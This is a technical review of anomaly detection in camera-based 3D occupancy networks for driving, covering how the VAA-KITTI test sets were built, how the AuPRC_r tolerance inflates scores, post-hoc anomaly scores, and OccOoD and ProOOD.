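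De Jorge and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of how realistic the painted objects are. They trained networks on street images with painted animals and tested them on photographs of real ones. Segmenter reached an mIoU of 92.4%, close to the 94.8% it reached after training on real animals. DeepLabv3+ reached only 30.4%, compared with 80.6% after training on real animals, though it also performed poorly on real photographs of classes it already knew from street images. Painted animals evidently have much in common with real ones, but networks vary widely in how much of this they learn.

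### Giving the painted object a position

A painted object has no lidar returns, so its distance has to come from an estimate. Zhang and colleagues ran Depth Anything V2, a depth estimation model, on the original and the painted images. Its output, which they call pseudo-depth, is not reliable in metres, so they corrected it with real lidar points from the scene. For each sampled point p, they computed

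u = K(Rp + t) / [Rp + t]_z

d = ‖Rp + t‖

where R and t are the rotation and shift that carry the point into the camera's coordinates, K is the camera matrix and the subscript z marks the component along the viewing axis. The result u is the pixel where the point appears, and d is its distance from the camera in metres.

Each lidar point thus pairs a pseudo-depth with a measured distance. Support vector regression fits a curve to these pairs, ignoring errors below a chosen tolerance. The curve converts the pseudo-depth of the object's pixels into metres.

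Here d is the straight-line distance, whereas the usual lifting formula uses depth along the viewing axis. Using d as the depth in that formula would put objects at the edges of KITTI's wide images about 30% too far away.

Even without such mistakes, the positions are approximate. The regression learns from real surfaces, and the painted object has no measured position to check the estimate against. A 10% error would move the object by 1 m at 10 m, which is five voxels, and by 3 m at 30 m. The distance tolerance in AuPRC_r, which Zhang and colleagues set between 0.8 and 1.2 m, also allows for such errors in the labels.

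The depth map covers only the side of the object that faces the camera, and the pipeline has no stated step for filling in the rest. A box that should fill 27 voxels may therefore have labels on only about nine at its front. If a network correctly predicts the whole box and a detector flags all of it, some of the flagged voxels lie outside the labelled anomaly.

The last step inserts the object into the voxel grid by ray marching, which means following a straight line from the camera in small steps. With the camera at C and an anomalous voxel at A, the position after k steps is

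c_k = C + k · (A − C) / ‖A − C‖

The software rounds each position to the nearest voxel, then marks the voxel at the end of the line as occupied and the voxels before it as empty. For an object 10 m away, this empties about 49 voxels along each line. The rule makes sense because the image shows the object with nothing in front of it. But if the depth estimate puts a dog behind a parked car instead of in front of it, the rule labels the car's voxels along those lines as empty.

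### From 30,000 images to 500

Three annotators reviewed more than 30,000 painted images. They rejected poor-quality images, implausibly placed objects and objects that were not out of place, such as birds in the sky or garbage bags beside a sidewalk. They kept about 3% of the images, 500 for VAA-KITTI and 500 for its companion, VAA-KITTI-360.

The anomalies fall into 26 categories, including animals, furniture and garbage bags. The mix is fairly even in VAA-KITTI-360 but deliberately skewed in VAA-KITTI, where a few common categories can heavily affect the overall score. The screening probably favoured objects that are large, sharply defined and easy to recognise. Real hazards are often distant, dark or half hidden, so the anomalies in these sets may be easier to detect than those in real driving.

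### Separate drives for training and testing

The VAA-KITTI images come from sequences 07, 09 and 10, which belong to SemanticKITTI's standard training set. A network with standard weights has already seen these streets in training, so the painted patch may be the only unfamiliar thing in the image, which would make almost any detector look better than it is. *ProOOD* therefore trains only on sequences 00 to 06. Training on seven sequences instead of ten slightly lowered OccOoD's mIoU on ordinary scenes, from 16.80% to 15.86%.

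| Test set | Size | Anomalies | Source of their positions | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAA-KITTI | 500 images from 3 drives | Painted | Estimated depth | SemanticKITTI, sequences 00 to 06 |
| VAA-KITTI-360 | 500 images from 1 drive | Painted | Estimated depth | SSCBench-KITTI-360, standard training drives |
| VAA-STU | 578 images from 2 drives | Real | Lidar points | SemanticKITTI |
| AnoVox | 1,228 scenarios | Simulated | Simulator | Simulated drives without anomalies |

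VAA-STU is the only one of the four with real anomalies. Zhang and colleagues took two sequences with many anomalies from STU, a lidar dataset, and converted their point labels into voxel labels. The anomalies' positions are more reliable than estimated ones, but the labels cover only surfaces the laser hit.

Results on VAA-STU are hard to interpret because the objects, sensors and roads are all new to the network. *UniOcc* (2025) notes that occupancy models trained on one driving dataset often do not work directly on another, partly because the sensors differ. SGN scores about half as high on VAA-STU as on VAA-KITTI, and either the real objects or the unfamiliar camera could be the cause. Comparing anomaly scores on ordinary STU and KITTI scenes would help separate these causes. If normal roads and buildings get high anomaly scores in STU, the change of surroundings explains at least part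 of the drop.

The number of images also exaggerates how much evidence these sets contain. Nearby frames share the same street, light and parked cars, so they tend to produce the same errors. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent samples that would be equally informative:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of images, m is the number per drive and ρ is the correlation between results from the same drive. For 500 images from three equally long drives, a correlation of only 0.05 leaves the equivalent of about 54 independent images, and one of 0.01 leaves about 188. These correlations are invented, and the real value will depend on the detector. VAA-KITTI-360 cannot provide an estimate of it, because a single drive contains no information about how results vary between drives.

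### Checklist for a new test set

- Search the training drives for every object you plan to use as an anomaly. If it appears there, the network has seen it, whatever the class list says.
- If the class list has an "other object" label, look at the training voxels that carry it. Where they include wheelie bins, a wheelie bin is a known object and "other object" is the correct answer, with no alarm. VAA-KITTI-360 needs this check, because "other-object" is a known class there, but the set uses the same 26 anomaly categories as VAA-KITTI.
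- If the dataset's makers dropped such a label before training, as in SemanticKITTI, its objects may still appear in the training images. Report results for these separately from results for objects that the network has never seen.
- Keep whole drives out of training, and report the score for each test drive as well as the average.
- Paint some known objects with the same tool and in the same places as the anomalies, then count how many of them the detector flags.
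- Include plenty of frames without anomalies. In AnoVox's anomaly scenarios, only 14.8% of the camera frames show one, which is still far more than a car would meet on an ordinary day.
- Record each object's category, distance and size in voxels, and check the sizes for two-metre cats.
- Place a few dozen real objects on a closed road and record them with the same car and sensors as the training data. Even a small set like this can show whether the detector that does best on painted objects also does best on real ones.

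## Measuring detection voxel by voxel

An anomaly fills very little of a driving scene, so a detector can have a low false-alarm rate and still be wrong most of the times it flags something. Suppose a scene has 100,000 occupied voxels, and a cube 1 m on a side fills 125 of them. A detector flags all 125, but also 1% of the other 99,875, which is about 999 voxels. Its precision is

125 / (125 + 999) = 11.1%

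so roughly eight of every nine flagged voxels are false alarms. To reach a precision of 50%, the detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate to 0.125%. If it also scored the empty voxels, a 1% rate over the full grid of 2.1 million would produce about 21,000 false alarms and a precision of 0.6%.

In general, if π is the share of voxels that are anomalous, R the recall and F the false-alarm rate, then

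precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

AuROC does not depend on π, so it is barely affected by this problem. In the same scene, suppose the 999 false alarms get the highest scores, followed by the 125 anomalous voxels and then everything else. Each anomalous voxel still outranks 99% of the normal ones, so AuROC is 99%, but the area under the precision-recall curve is only 5.8%. In *Neural Distribution Prior*, Li (2026) favours average precision, a standard way to compute that area, because anomalous points are also very rare in lidar data.

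### A tolerance for position errors

Camera-based networks often put an object in slightly the wrong place. A strict comparison would count a box predicted 0.6 m too far away as a missed anomaly and a false alarm, although a driver would call it a good warning. Zhang and colleagues therefore introduced AuPRC_r in the OccOoD paper, with a tolerance radius r:

Precision_r = TP_r / (TP_r + FP_r)

Recall_r = TP_r / (TP_r + FN_r)

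AuPRC_r = ∫₀¹ Precision_r d(Recall_r)

TP_r, FP_r and FN_r are the true positives, false positives and false negatives within that tolerance. The researchers widen the labelled anomaly by 4, 5 or 6 voxels, which gives radii of 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 m.

The formulas don't define a true positive after the widening, and at least two rules are natural. The first treats every voxel in the widened region as a positive that the detector should flag. The second treats a flagged voxel as correct if it lies within r of the anomaly, and an anomalous voxel as found if any flagged voxel lies within r of it.

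The choice of rule greatly affects recall. Widening the 1 m cube by 1.2 m turns its 125 voxels into about 3,600. A detector that flags exactly the original cube has a recall of 3.4% under the first rule and 100% under the second. Under the second rule, flagging only a single voxel at the cube's centre would also give 100% recall.

Zhang and colleagues write that they account for the resulting increases in false negatives and true negatives, but they do not give the rule. The claim is also puzzling, because widening the positive region leaves fewer negatives. Readers can check OccOoD's code. According to the project page, Zhang and colleagues released it in August 2025 with instructions for evaluation, and planned to release the test data once the paper was accepted.

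### What the tolerance does to the score

A detector that assigns scores at random has an expected precision equal to the share of positives, whatever the threshold. If the widened region counts as positive, a larger radius therefore raises the score of pure guessing. For a cube of side s, widened by r with rounded edges and corners, the volume is

V = s³ + 6s²r + 3πsr² + (4/3)πr³

The table applies this to a 1 m cube in the SemanticKITTI grid, which covers about 16,800 cubic metres. The calculation assumes that the whole region lies inside the grid and that every voxel is counted.

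| Tolerance | Volume counted as anomalous (m³) | Score of a random detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.006% |
| 0.8 m | 14.0 | 0.08% |
| 1.0 m | 20.6 | 0.12% |
| 1.2 m | 29.0 | 0.17% |

The random score grows 29-fold but stays tiny, so luck alone is unlikely to explain published scores of 20% or 30%. A simple rule that uses only position could do much better. Suppose the cube stands in the car's lane, with about 20 of the widened region's 29 cubic metres above the road. A rule that flags all the space over the next 20 m of lane, 4 m wide and 2.2 m high, covers 176 cubic metres. If that block contains all 20 cubic metres, the rule has a precision of about 11% without using the image. With no tolerance, its precision would be 0.6%.

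This example is invented, and the result on a real test set would depend on where the anomalies are. But 11% is not far below VoxDet's published score of 14.02% on VAA-KITTI. A fair comparison would include the score of a random detector at each radius, computed with the same code on the same scenes, and the best score achievable from position alone.

The published results already suggest how much the radius matters. In Zhang and colleagues' ProOOD paper, these are the scores on VAA-KITTI-360:

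| Network | AuPRC_r at 0.8 m (%) | At 1.0 m (%) | At 1.2 m (%) | AuROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxDet | 11.79 | 25.08 | 48.49 | 50.76 |
| SGN | 13.27 | 28.57 | 52.99 | 47.27 |
| OccOoD | 14.26 | 29.72 | 54.35 | 47.84 |

Increasing the radius from 0.8 to 1.2 m raises every network's score by 36 to 41 points. At 1.2 m, the best and worst networks are less than 6 points apart. The networks rank in the same order at all three radii, but a score such as 54% is hard to interpret without its radius. An error of 1.2 m may be too large for a planner that must decide which side of an object to pass on.

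### Ignoring voxels predicted empty

A change to a method can also improve one of AuROC and AuPRC_r while worsening the other. On VAA-KITTI, Zhang and colleagues tested OccOoD with and without its rule that assigns the lowest anomaly score to voxels predicted empty. The rule raised AuPRC_r from 14.86% to 31.83% and lowered AuROC from 76.59% to 65.50%.

A network is often uncertain about empty voxels, for example near the edges of objects, and without the rule many of them get high anomaly scores. Removing them leaves fewer false alarms at the top of the ranking, which raises AuPRC_r because that part of the ranking affects it most. But the rule also sends an anomalous voxel to the bottom of the ranking if the network has marked it as empty. AuROC falls because it compares that voxel with every normal voxel in the scene.

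Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher AuROC without the rule to the use of uncertainty in empty voxels. They prefer AuPRC_r because anomalies are so rare, which is a good reason when judging false alarms. The drop in AuROC with the rule still matters, because it probably reflects solid objects that the network missed.

The effect of the rule can be written down exactly. Let a be the share of anomalous voxels that the network predicts as occupied, and b the same share for normal voxels. Let A be the AuROC among the voxels predicted occupied. Now draw one anomalous and one normal voxel at random. If only the anomalous voxel is predicted occupied, it has the higher score. If only the normal one is, the anomalous voxel loses. If both are predicted empty, they tie, which counts as half a win. If both are predicted occupied, the anomalous voxel wins with probability A. Adding these up gives

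AuROC = a(1 − b) + ½(1 − a)(1 − b) + abA

which simplifies to

AuROC = ½ + (a − b)/2 + ab(A − ½)

When b is small, the last term is small too. AuROC then depends mainly on whether the network predicts anomalous voxels as occupied more often than normal ones, and depends little on the anomaly scores themselves.

This also helps to explain the AuROC values below 50% on VAA-KITTI-360. At 47.84%, OccOoD's ranking of all the voxels compared is worse than guessing, since a random normal voxel scores higher than a random anomalous one slightly more often than the reverse. If the scores of occupied voxels carried no information (A = ½), the formula would put b about 4 percentage points above a, meaning that the network predicts anomalous voxels as occupied less often than normal ones.

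A detector with such an AuROC can still give a few anomalous voxels very high scores. This can produce good precision at low recall, even if most other anomalous voxels rank at the bottom. The tolerance can then raise AuPRC_r further.

The formula can be used to estimate how many anomalous voxels OccOoD's network misses, though a direct count would be far better. If a tenth of normal voxels are predicted occupied and A is ½, the AuROC of 65.50% on VAA-KITTI implies that a is 41%, so the network would mark 59% of anomalous voxels as empty. The same calculation for VAA-KITTI-360 gives 94% marked as empty, which is hard to reconcile with an AuPRC_r above 50% unless most of that score comes from the tolerance. The assumptions may be wrong, since the evaluation might leave out most empty space or use widened labels for AuROC as well.

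The rule also gives a huge number of voxels exactly the same score, which leaves a long gap in the precision-recall curve. Anyone reimplementing the metric should check how their software handles this gap, because joining its two ends with a straight line inflates the score. Suppose a detector finds 40% of anomalous voxels at a constant precision of 50%, and the other 60% are among the tied empty voxels. The area under the curve is about 20%, because precision falls to nearly zero once the threshold includes the empty voxels. The straight line adds another 15 percentage points, for a score of 35%. Average precision avoids this error because it is computed in steps.

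### Different results for the same detector

The OccOoD paper reports an AuPRC_r of 31.83% for its method on VAA-KITTI at 1.2 m, while the ProOOD paper reports 23.42% for the same method. An earlier version of the OccOoD paper reports 38.69%. SGN's results moved in the same direction.

| Where the results appear | SGN, AuPRC_r (%) | OccOoD, AuPRC_r (%) | SGN, AuROC (%) | OccOoD, AuROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
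| OccOoD paper, earlier version | 35.09 | 38.69 | 65.99 | 65.91 |
| OccOoD paper, current version | 27.10 | 31.83 | 65.40 | 65.50 |
| ProOOD paper | 22.93 | 23.42 | 60.51 | 61.96 |

None of these versions explains the differences. A change in the training split is a plausible cause. ProOOD uses fewer training drives for VAA-KITTI, but it uses the usual SemanticKITTI training for VAA-STU, where the two papers agree on OccOoD's results.

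But the earlier OccOoD paper and ProOOD both list an mIoU of 11.10% for SGN on VAA-KITTI, and their scores for all 19 classes match to two decimal places. Two separately trained networks would almost never match this closely. Either both papers used the same SGN network and the anomaly scores, labels or counting changed, or ProOOD copied the accuracy figures from OccOoD and reran only the anomaly test.

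The results for VAA-KITTI-360 changed even more. The earlier version reports an AuPRC_r of 29.21% and an AuROC of 67.34% for OccOoD, compared with 54.35% and 47.84% in ProOOD. AuPRC_r nearly doubled, while AuROC fell below chance. A somewhat different network seems unlikely to have caused this, and a change in the labels or the evaluation code seems more plausible. There may also be simple errors, since ProOOD lists the same AuROC for VoxDet, 59.52%, on VAA-KITTI and VAA-STU.

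These differences matter because the methods' scores are close. OccOoD leads SGN on VAA-KITTI by 4.73 points in the current OccOoD paper and by 0.49 points in ProOOD, while OccOoD's score differs by 8.41 points between the two papers. A new method should therefore be compared with older ones by running all of them through one evaluation script, never by copying a number from another paper's table.

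### What to report

AuPRC_r is worth keeping to compare detectors with earlier work, but an engineer deciding whether a detector is good enough for a vehicle needs other numbers too.

Recall per object is the most useful measure, because counting voxels gives large objects too much weight. In a test with one cow of 1,000 voxels and nine boxes of 27 voxels each, a detector that finds only the cow has a voxel recall of 80% but an object recall of 10%.

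The report has to define when an object counts as found, and this rule should be set before anyone looks at the results. The lidar benchmark STU requires a predicted object to overlap the real one with an IoU above 50%, as Li describes. This is strict for a camera-based network, because a 1 m cube fails if its predicted position is off by more than 33 cm along one axis. For an emergency braking function, a minimum number of flagged voxels within a stated distance of the object may be a better test.

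Object recall should also be broken down by distance and size. One of ProOOD's published failure cases shows it missing a distant anomaly, and two failure cases in the earlier OccOoD paper show the network labeling low objects as empty space or road. An overall average could hide both weaknesses. However, the breakdown needs many objects. If each image contains one object, splitting 500 images into four distance bands and three sizes leaves an average of about 42 objects per group. Even with 50 objects in a group, detecting 45 gives a 95% confidence interval for recall of roughly 79% to 96%, assuming the objects are independent.

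The next two measures are the share of anomalous voxels that the occupancy network marks as empty and the number of objects it misses entirely as a result. Both are easy to compute from the occupancy labels and need no threshold. Su uses a similar measure for known classes in *Α-OCC*, reporting a 45% improvement in "occupied recall" for safety-critical classes with a 3.4% reduction in performance. Applying it to anomalies would distinguish failures of the occupancy network from failures of the anomaly score.

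Reports should also include FPR95, the false-alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of anomalous voxels. It should be read alongside the share of anomalous voxels that the network marks as empty. If that share exceeds 5% and the method gives all empty voxels the lowest score, reaching 95% requires flagging the entire grid, so FPR95 is 100%. In that case, it helps to report a second, clearly labelled value for only the anomalous voxels that the network predicted as occupied.

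False alarms are easier to interpret as a rate per kilometre or per hour than as a percentage of voxels. Computing this rate requires grouping neighbouring flagged voxels into objects and following them over time. At ten frames per second, a bush flagged for two seconds then counts as one alarm instead of 20. At the same frame rate, one new false alarm per 1,000 frames adds up to 36 per hour, or 0.72 per kilometre at 50 km/h.

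These rates have to be measured on long, ordinary drives. The 500 images in VAA-KITTI cover only 50 seconds of driving at ten frames per second, and they were selected because they contain anomalies. False alarms and object recall should be measured at the same threshold. Otherwise, a report could combine the recall of a sensitive setting with the false-alarm rate of a less sensitive one.

Evaluations should report mIoU on known classes, both overall and for tail classes separately, using the same network that produced the anomaly scores. They should also state how often the detector flags real bicycles, motorcycles and people as anomalies. A method could improve its anomaly recall by treating every rare object as unknown, and neither mIoU nor AuPRC_r alone would make that obvious.

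## Scoring anomalies without retraining the network

A post-hoc score turns a trained network's outputs into an anomaly score without further training, so it takes less compute to try than any other kind of detector. On the SemanticKITTI grid, a network with 20 labels produces about 42 million logits per frame, and a score needs only a few operations on each. By comparison, the ProOOD paper by Zhang and colleagues reports that SGN needs about 522 billion operations per frame.

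### Four standard scores

Let lₖ be the logit of class k at one voxel and pₖ its softmax probability. Researchers commonly use four scores, written here so that a higher value means a more anomalous voxel:

- Maximum softmax probability: 1 − maxₖ pₖ
- Maximum logit: −maxₖ lₖ
- Entropy: −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ
- Energy: −log Σₖ exp(lₖ)

In an invented example, a network assigns two voxels logits for the classes motorcycle, car and fence, in that order. The first voxel has logits of 8, 1 and 0, whose exponentials add up to about 2,984.7, so softmax gives "motorcycle" a probability of 99.9%. The second has logits of 2, 1.5 and 1, whose exponentials add up to 14.59, so the probability of "motorcycle" is 50.6%.

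| Anomaly score | Logits (8, 1, 0) | Logits (2, 1.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.001 | 0.494 |
| Maximum logit | −8 | −2 |
| Entropy | 0.010 | 1.020 |
| Energy | −8.00 | −2.68 |

All four scores rate the voxel with logits of 2, 1.5 and 1 as more anomalous, but they can disagree in other cases.

The maximum softmax probability is the oldest of the four baselines. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier. Its average confidence was 91%, which makes no sense as a probability of being right. But real digits usually got even higher confidence, so the score still separated digits from noise with an AuROC of 90%.

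Entropy also takes into account the probabilities of the less likely classes. If one voxel is 50% road and 50% parking, and another is 50% road with the rest spread evenly over 19 other labels, their maximum probabilities are equal but their entropies are 0.69 and 2.17. The difference may be small in practice. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a score closely related to entropy, and its results were highly correlated with those of the maximum probability.

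Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) point out in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that both scores have trouble with similar classes. If a network can't tell whether a rider is a bicyclist or a motorcyclist, it may give both classes a logit of 8. Each class then has a probability of about 50%, which makes an ordinary rider look anomalous. The maximum logit is still 8, so using it as the score doesn't flag the rider.

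On photographs, the advantage of using the maximum logit instead of the maximum probability depended on the classes. Average AuROC rose from 76.0% to 85.8% for a classifier of 365 kinds of place, but only from 90.08% to 90.22% on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are quite distinct. Occupancy networks have only about 20 labels, but several overlap. The maximum logit also beat the other baselines at scoring individual pixels in driving images.

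Energy is a smoothed version of the maximum logit, and Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed it for this purpose in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. They relate it to softmax confidence by the identity

log maxₖ pₖ = maxₖ lₖ − log Σₖ exp(lₖ)

Both terms on the right tend to be large for familiar input, so subtracting one from the other discards useful information. In one of the paper's examples, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. The logits (5, 2, 1) and (−1, −4, −5) from the earlier example show the same effect, with identical probabilities but energies of −5.07 and 0.93.

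Liu and colleagues set a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 test images. With energy as the score, the average share of OOD images wrongly accepted fell from 51% to 33%. Average AuROC improved by only about one point, and it fell on textures and house numbers.

Training does not directly control the overall level of the logits, which weakens the theoretical case for using energy as an anomaly score. The argument is that training lowers the energy of familiar input by raising the logit of the correct class. But if every logit at a voxel rises by 3, the energy falls by 3 and the cross-entropy loss stays the same. The level that energy and the maximum logit measure may therefore differ between classes for reasons unrelated to novelty. For example, a class weight of 1.8 in the loss adds about 0.59 to a class's logit, which would make a garbage bag misclassified as "bicycle" look slightly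 more familiar.

### Confident mistakes

Suppose the voxel with logits of 8, 1 and 0 lies on a box, and the one with logits of 2, 1.5 and 1 lies on a real motorcycle half hidden behind a car. The network labels both "motorcycle". The real motorcycle is more anomalous by all four scores, so any threshold low enough to flag the box also flags the motorcycle.

Any score computed only from a voxel's own logits is the same for two voxels with the same logits. If a box gets exactly the logits of a typical motorcycle, no such score can differ between them, and a detector has to use other information, such as the surrounding voxels, the feature vectors inside the network or the original image.

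The standard scores can also be high where known classes are hard to predict. Voxels on the hidden side of a van or at the edge of a parking space can have high entropy with no unknown object nearby. A scene probably contains far more of these voxels than anomalous ones, so they can easily make up most of the highest-scoring voxels.

### OccOoD's score

OccOoD uses different scores for objects and surfaces. If the network gives a voxel an object label, such as "car" or "person", the method compares the voxel's logits with the average for that class:

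S = 1 − (l · l̄) / (‖l‖ ‖l̄‖)

Here l is the voxel's logit vector and l̄ is the mean logit vector of the predicted class. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, so S is zero when they point in the same direction and grows as the angle widens. Zhang and colleagues reason that the logits of a known object form a compact cluster, and that those of an anomaly should lie away from the cluster's centre.

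This score can catch some confident mistakes because it uses the whole pattern of logits. Suppose a typical motorcycle has logits of 8, 1 and 0 for motorcycle, car and fence, and the box has logits of 8, −4 and 3. The network classifies the box as a motorcycle with 99.3% confidence. The box's maximum logit is the same as the typical motorcycle's, and its energy is almost the same, at −8.01. But its fence logit is higher and its car logit is lower, so the cosine is only 0.79 and the score is 0.21.

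However, the cosine ignores vector length. A voxel with logits of 0.8, 0.1 and 0 points in the same direction as the typical motorcycle, so its score is zero. Yet its confidence is only 51%, and it would be much more anomalous than the typical motorcycle under all four standard scores.

OccOoD uses entropy to score surfaces such as road and vegetation, on the grounds that an anomaly there should make the network uncertain. It gives these scores a lower weight so that voxels labelled as objects take priority. As a result, the method may miss an anomaly labelled "road". If the weight were one half, for instance, even a completely uncertain road voxel would rank below a moderately unusual car voxel.

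Finally, OccOoD rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and gives voxels predicted empty the lowest value. This raises AuPRC_r, but the method can't flag objects that the network mistook for empty space.

### When the anomaly sets the class mean

The cosine score needs a class mean computed mostly from voxels that really belong to the class. In OccOoD, Zhang and colleagues describe the mean only as that of "the same class". Their later paper, ProOOD, uses the same formula and averages over voxels in the current scene that the network confidently assigned to that class. If OccOoD does the same, the mean can include the anomaly being scored.

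The table continues the example of the box and the real motorcycle. It assumes that all voxels on an object have the same logits.

| Box's share of voxels labelled "motorcycle" | Score of the box | Score of the real motorcycle |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| 27% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 80% | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.00 | – |

At 50%, the real motorcycle already scores slightly higher than the box. At 100%, the box is the only thing in the scene labelled "motorcycle", so the mean comes entirely from the box and the box looks perfectly normal. A real box's logits would vary a little from voxel to voxel, but the scores would still measure only how far each voxel is from the box's own mean.

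This failure is most likely with rare labels. On a street full of parked cars, a box labelled "car" is compared mainly with real cars. But motorcycles are so rare in SemanticKITTI that many scenes probably contain none, so a box labelled "motorcycle" may have nothing else to be compared with. The score is therefore weakest on CGFormer's typical mistake, confidently assigning a rare label.

A simple fix is to compute the class means once, on ordinary training drives, and store them. A new anomaly cannot affect the stored means, but they may fit poorly when the camera or lighting changes. EchoOOD, the score in ProOOD, also compares each voxel's features with class means learned during training.

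### The trained part of OccOoD

OccOoD refers to both a network and a score, and the network needs training. The network builds on SGN and adds Cross-Space Semantic Refinement, which combines voxel features with a bird's-eye view, a flat map of the scene from above in which each cell summarises a column of voxels.

The network first lifts image features into the voxel grid and selects voxels that are likely to be occupied. One branch compresses the whole grid into a bird's-eye map of its geometry. Another refines the selected voxels in 3D, then projects them onto the map by keeping the largest feature values in each column. The network combines these maps with a direct projection of the coarse 3D features:

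F = Σₖ Fₖ ⊙ Aₖ

Each Fₖ is one of the maps, Aₖ contains its learned weights, and ⊙ is cell-by-cell multiplication. The network turns the result back into voxel predictions and merges them with those of a separate voxel branch.

Voxels preserve detail, while the bird's-eye view makes wider context easier to use. Zhang and colleagues say that making the two agree reduces overconfident mistakes. But the projection may lose some features of a low box under a tree, because the box shares its columns with the leaves above it.

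The network has 38 million parameters and runs at 9 frames per second on an RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card. A car at 50 km/h moves about 1.5 m between frames.

### How much the score and the network each contribute

Two experiments on VAA-KITTI compare anomaly scores while keeping the network fixed. One uses OccOoD's network and the other uses ProOOD's version of SGN.

| Score | OccOoD network: AuPRC_r at 0.8 m (%) | At 1.2 m (%) | AuROC (%) | ProOOD network: AuPRC_r at 0.8 m (%) | AuROC (%) |
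|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Postpro" | 5.83 | 15.94 | 64.88 | 5.81 | 63.85 |
| Entropy | 7.11 | 19.95 | 65.19 | 7.38 | 66.24 |
| Energy | 7.24 | 20.05 | 64.78 | 6.80 | 66.69 |
| OccOoD's score | 17.15 | 31.83 | 65.50 | 14.47 | 64.20 |

"Postpro" is short for posterior probability, which suggests the maximum softmax probability. But Zhang and colleagues give its formula as 1 minus the largest logit, which ranks voxels exactly as the maximum logit does, so it is unclear which of the two standard scores they tested.

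OccOoD's score has roughly twice the AuPRC_r of entropy and energy at 0.8 m on both networks. Its AuROC is nearly the same as theirs on OccOoD's network and about two points lower on ProOOD's. This pattern would be expected if every score in the comparison gives empty voxels the lowest value, because AuROC then depends mostly on which voxels the network predicts as occupied.

The gain could come from the cosine comparison, from the lower weight on surfaces, or from both. Lowering the weight would remove many uncertain road and vegetation voxels from the top of the ranking, even without the cosine comparison. Using entropy for every class while keeping the lower weight on surfaces would test this.

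The contribution of the trained network shows up in the comparison with SGN. Zhang and colleagues report these results on all three test sets in the OccOoD paper:

| Test set | Network | AuPRC_r at 0.8 m (%) | At 1.0 m (%) | At 1.2 m (%) | AuROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAA-KITTI | SGN | 12.69 | 18.81 | 27.10 | 65.40 |
| VAA-KITTI | OccOoD | 17.15 | 23.48 | 31.83 | 65.50 |
| VAA-KITTI-360 | SGN | 12.24 | 24.89 | 45.15 | 45.06 |
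| VAA-KITTI-360 | OccOoD | 12.84 | 25.74 | 46.28 | 47.90 |
| VAA-STU | SGN | 2.91 | 5.74 | 11.32 | 64.51 |
| VAA-STU | OccOoD | 3.05 | 6.15 | 11.39 | 65.37 |

ProOOD's comparison applies OccOoD's score to SGN as well. If the OccOoD paper did the same, the trained network adds 4.5 points at 0.8 m on VAA-KITTI, while replacing energy with OccOoD's score adds 9.9, so most of the improvement on this test set would require no training. SGN with OccOoD's score also beats OccOoD's network with entropy or energy.

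On the other test sets, the trained network makes little difference. Its advantage at 0.8 m is 0.60 points on VAA-KITTI-360, where both networks have an AuROC below chance. On VAA-STU, the only set with real anomalies, the advantage is 0.14 points, and both networks reach about 3%. The large gain from the anomaly score itself appears on painted objects, so it needs to be confirmed on real ones.

### Choosing a score

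| Score | Worth using when | Likely to fail when |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | The software outputs only a label and its confidence | Similar classes share the probability |
| Entropy | All class probabilities are available, and anomalies tend to make the network uncertain | Hidden regions and class boundaries are also uncertain |
| Maximum logit or energy | Confusion between similar known classes causes many false alarms | Typical logits differ greatly between classes |
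| OccOoD's score | Anomalies get common object labels, and the scene contains real examples of those classes | The anomaly is labelled "road" or "empty", or dominates its class mean |

An engineer can compute all of these scores from the same saved logits, so there is no need to choose one in advance. At two bytes per logit, a full SemanticKITTI frame takes about 84 MB, so the 500 frames of VAA-KITTI take 42 GB. Saving only the voxels predicted occupied would cut this to roughly a tenth, but it would discard the logits of any object the network marked as empty.

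## Adding class prototypes to the network

OccOoD's score fails when an anomaly supplies most of the voxels averaged into its own class mean. ProOOD avoids this by also comparing each voxel with a prototype, an average feature vector for one class, computed from the training drives. Zhang and colleagues presented the method in June 2026 at CVPR, a large computer vision conference.

ProOOD adds modules that change the features inside an occupancy network, mainly for hidden voxels and for voxels that may belong to tail classes. It also includes an anomaly score called EchoOOD, which needs no training of its own. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as "plug-and-play" because it fits onto existing networks such as SGN and VoxDet without a redesign. However, the modules that change features do need training, and the published results come from networks trained with them.

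### A running average for each class

After each training batch, ProOOD moves the prototype of class k a small step towards that batch:

pₖ ← pₖ + β(mₖ − pₖ)

Here pₖ is the prototype and mₖ is the mean feature vector of the voxels in the batch that the dataset labels as class k. Using the dataset labels keeps voxels that the network wrongly assigns to class k out of the average. The step size β is 0.05, so if one component of the car prototype is 1.00 and the batch mean is 1.40, the new value is 1.02. If a batch contains no voxels of a class, that class's prototype doesn't change.

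A batch's influence halves after about 14 further updates. If batches were independent, the prototype would be about as precise as an unweighted average of (2 − β)/β = 39 batch means. That is enough for cars, but 39 batches containing bicycles may include only a few dozen different bicycles. A batch with two bicycle voxels also gets the same weight in the update as a batch with 500.

Early in training, the features are still poor and so are their averages. ProOOD therefore has a gate that keeps immature prototypes out of use while their updates continue. A prototype passes if three conditions hold:

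- Training has run for a minimum number of iterations, 750 for SGN and 1,500 for VoxDet on SemanticKITTI.
- The batch contains at least a few voxels of the class, for example two.
- The quality score qₖ = 1/(σₖ² + ε) is above a threshold, where σₖ² is the variance of the class's features in the batch and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

The listed threshold of 0.7 requires a variance below about 1.43. This could exclude the tail classes, since Zhang and colleagues describe the features of rare classes as highly variable. The quality score is also a weak test when a class has few voxels. Two neighbouring voxels on one bicycle probably have similar features and pass, while a batch with three different bicycles may fail even though it is the better sample.

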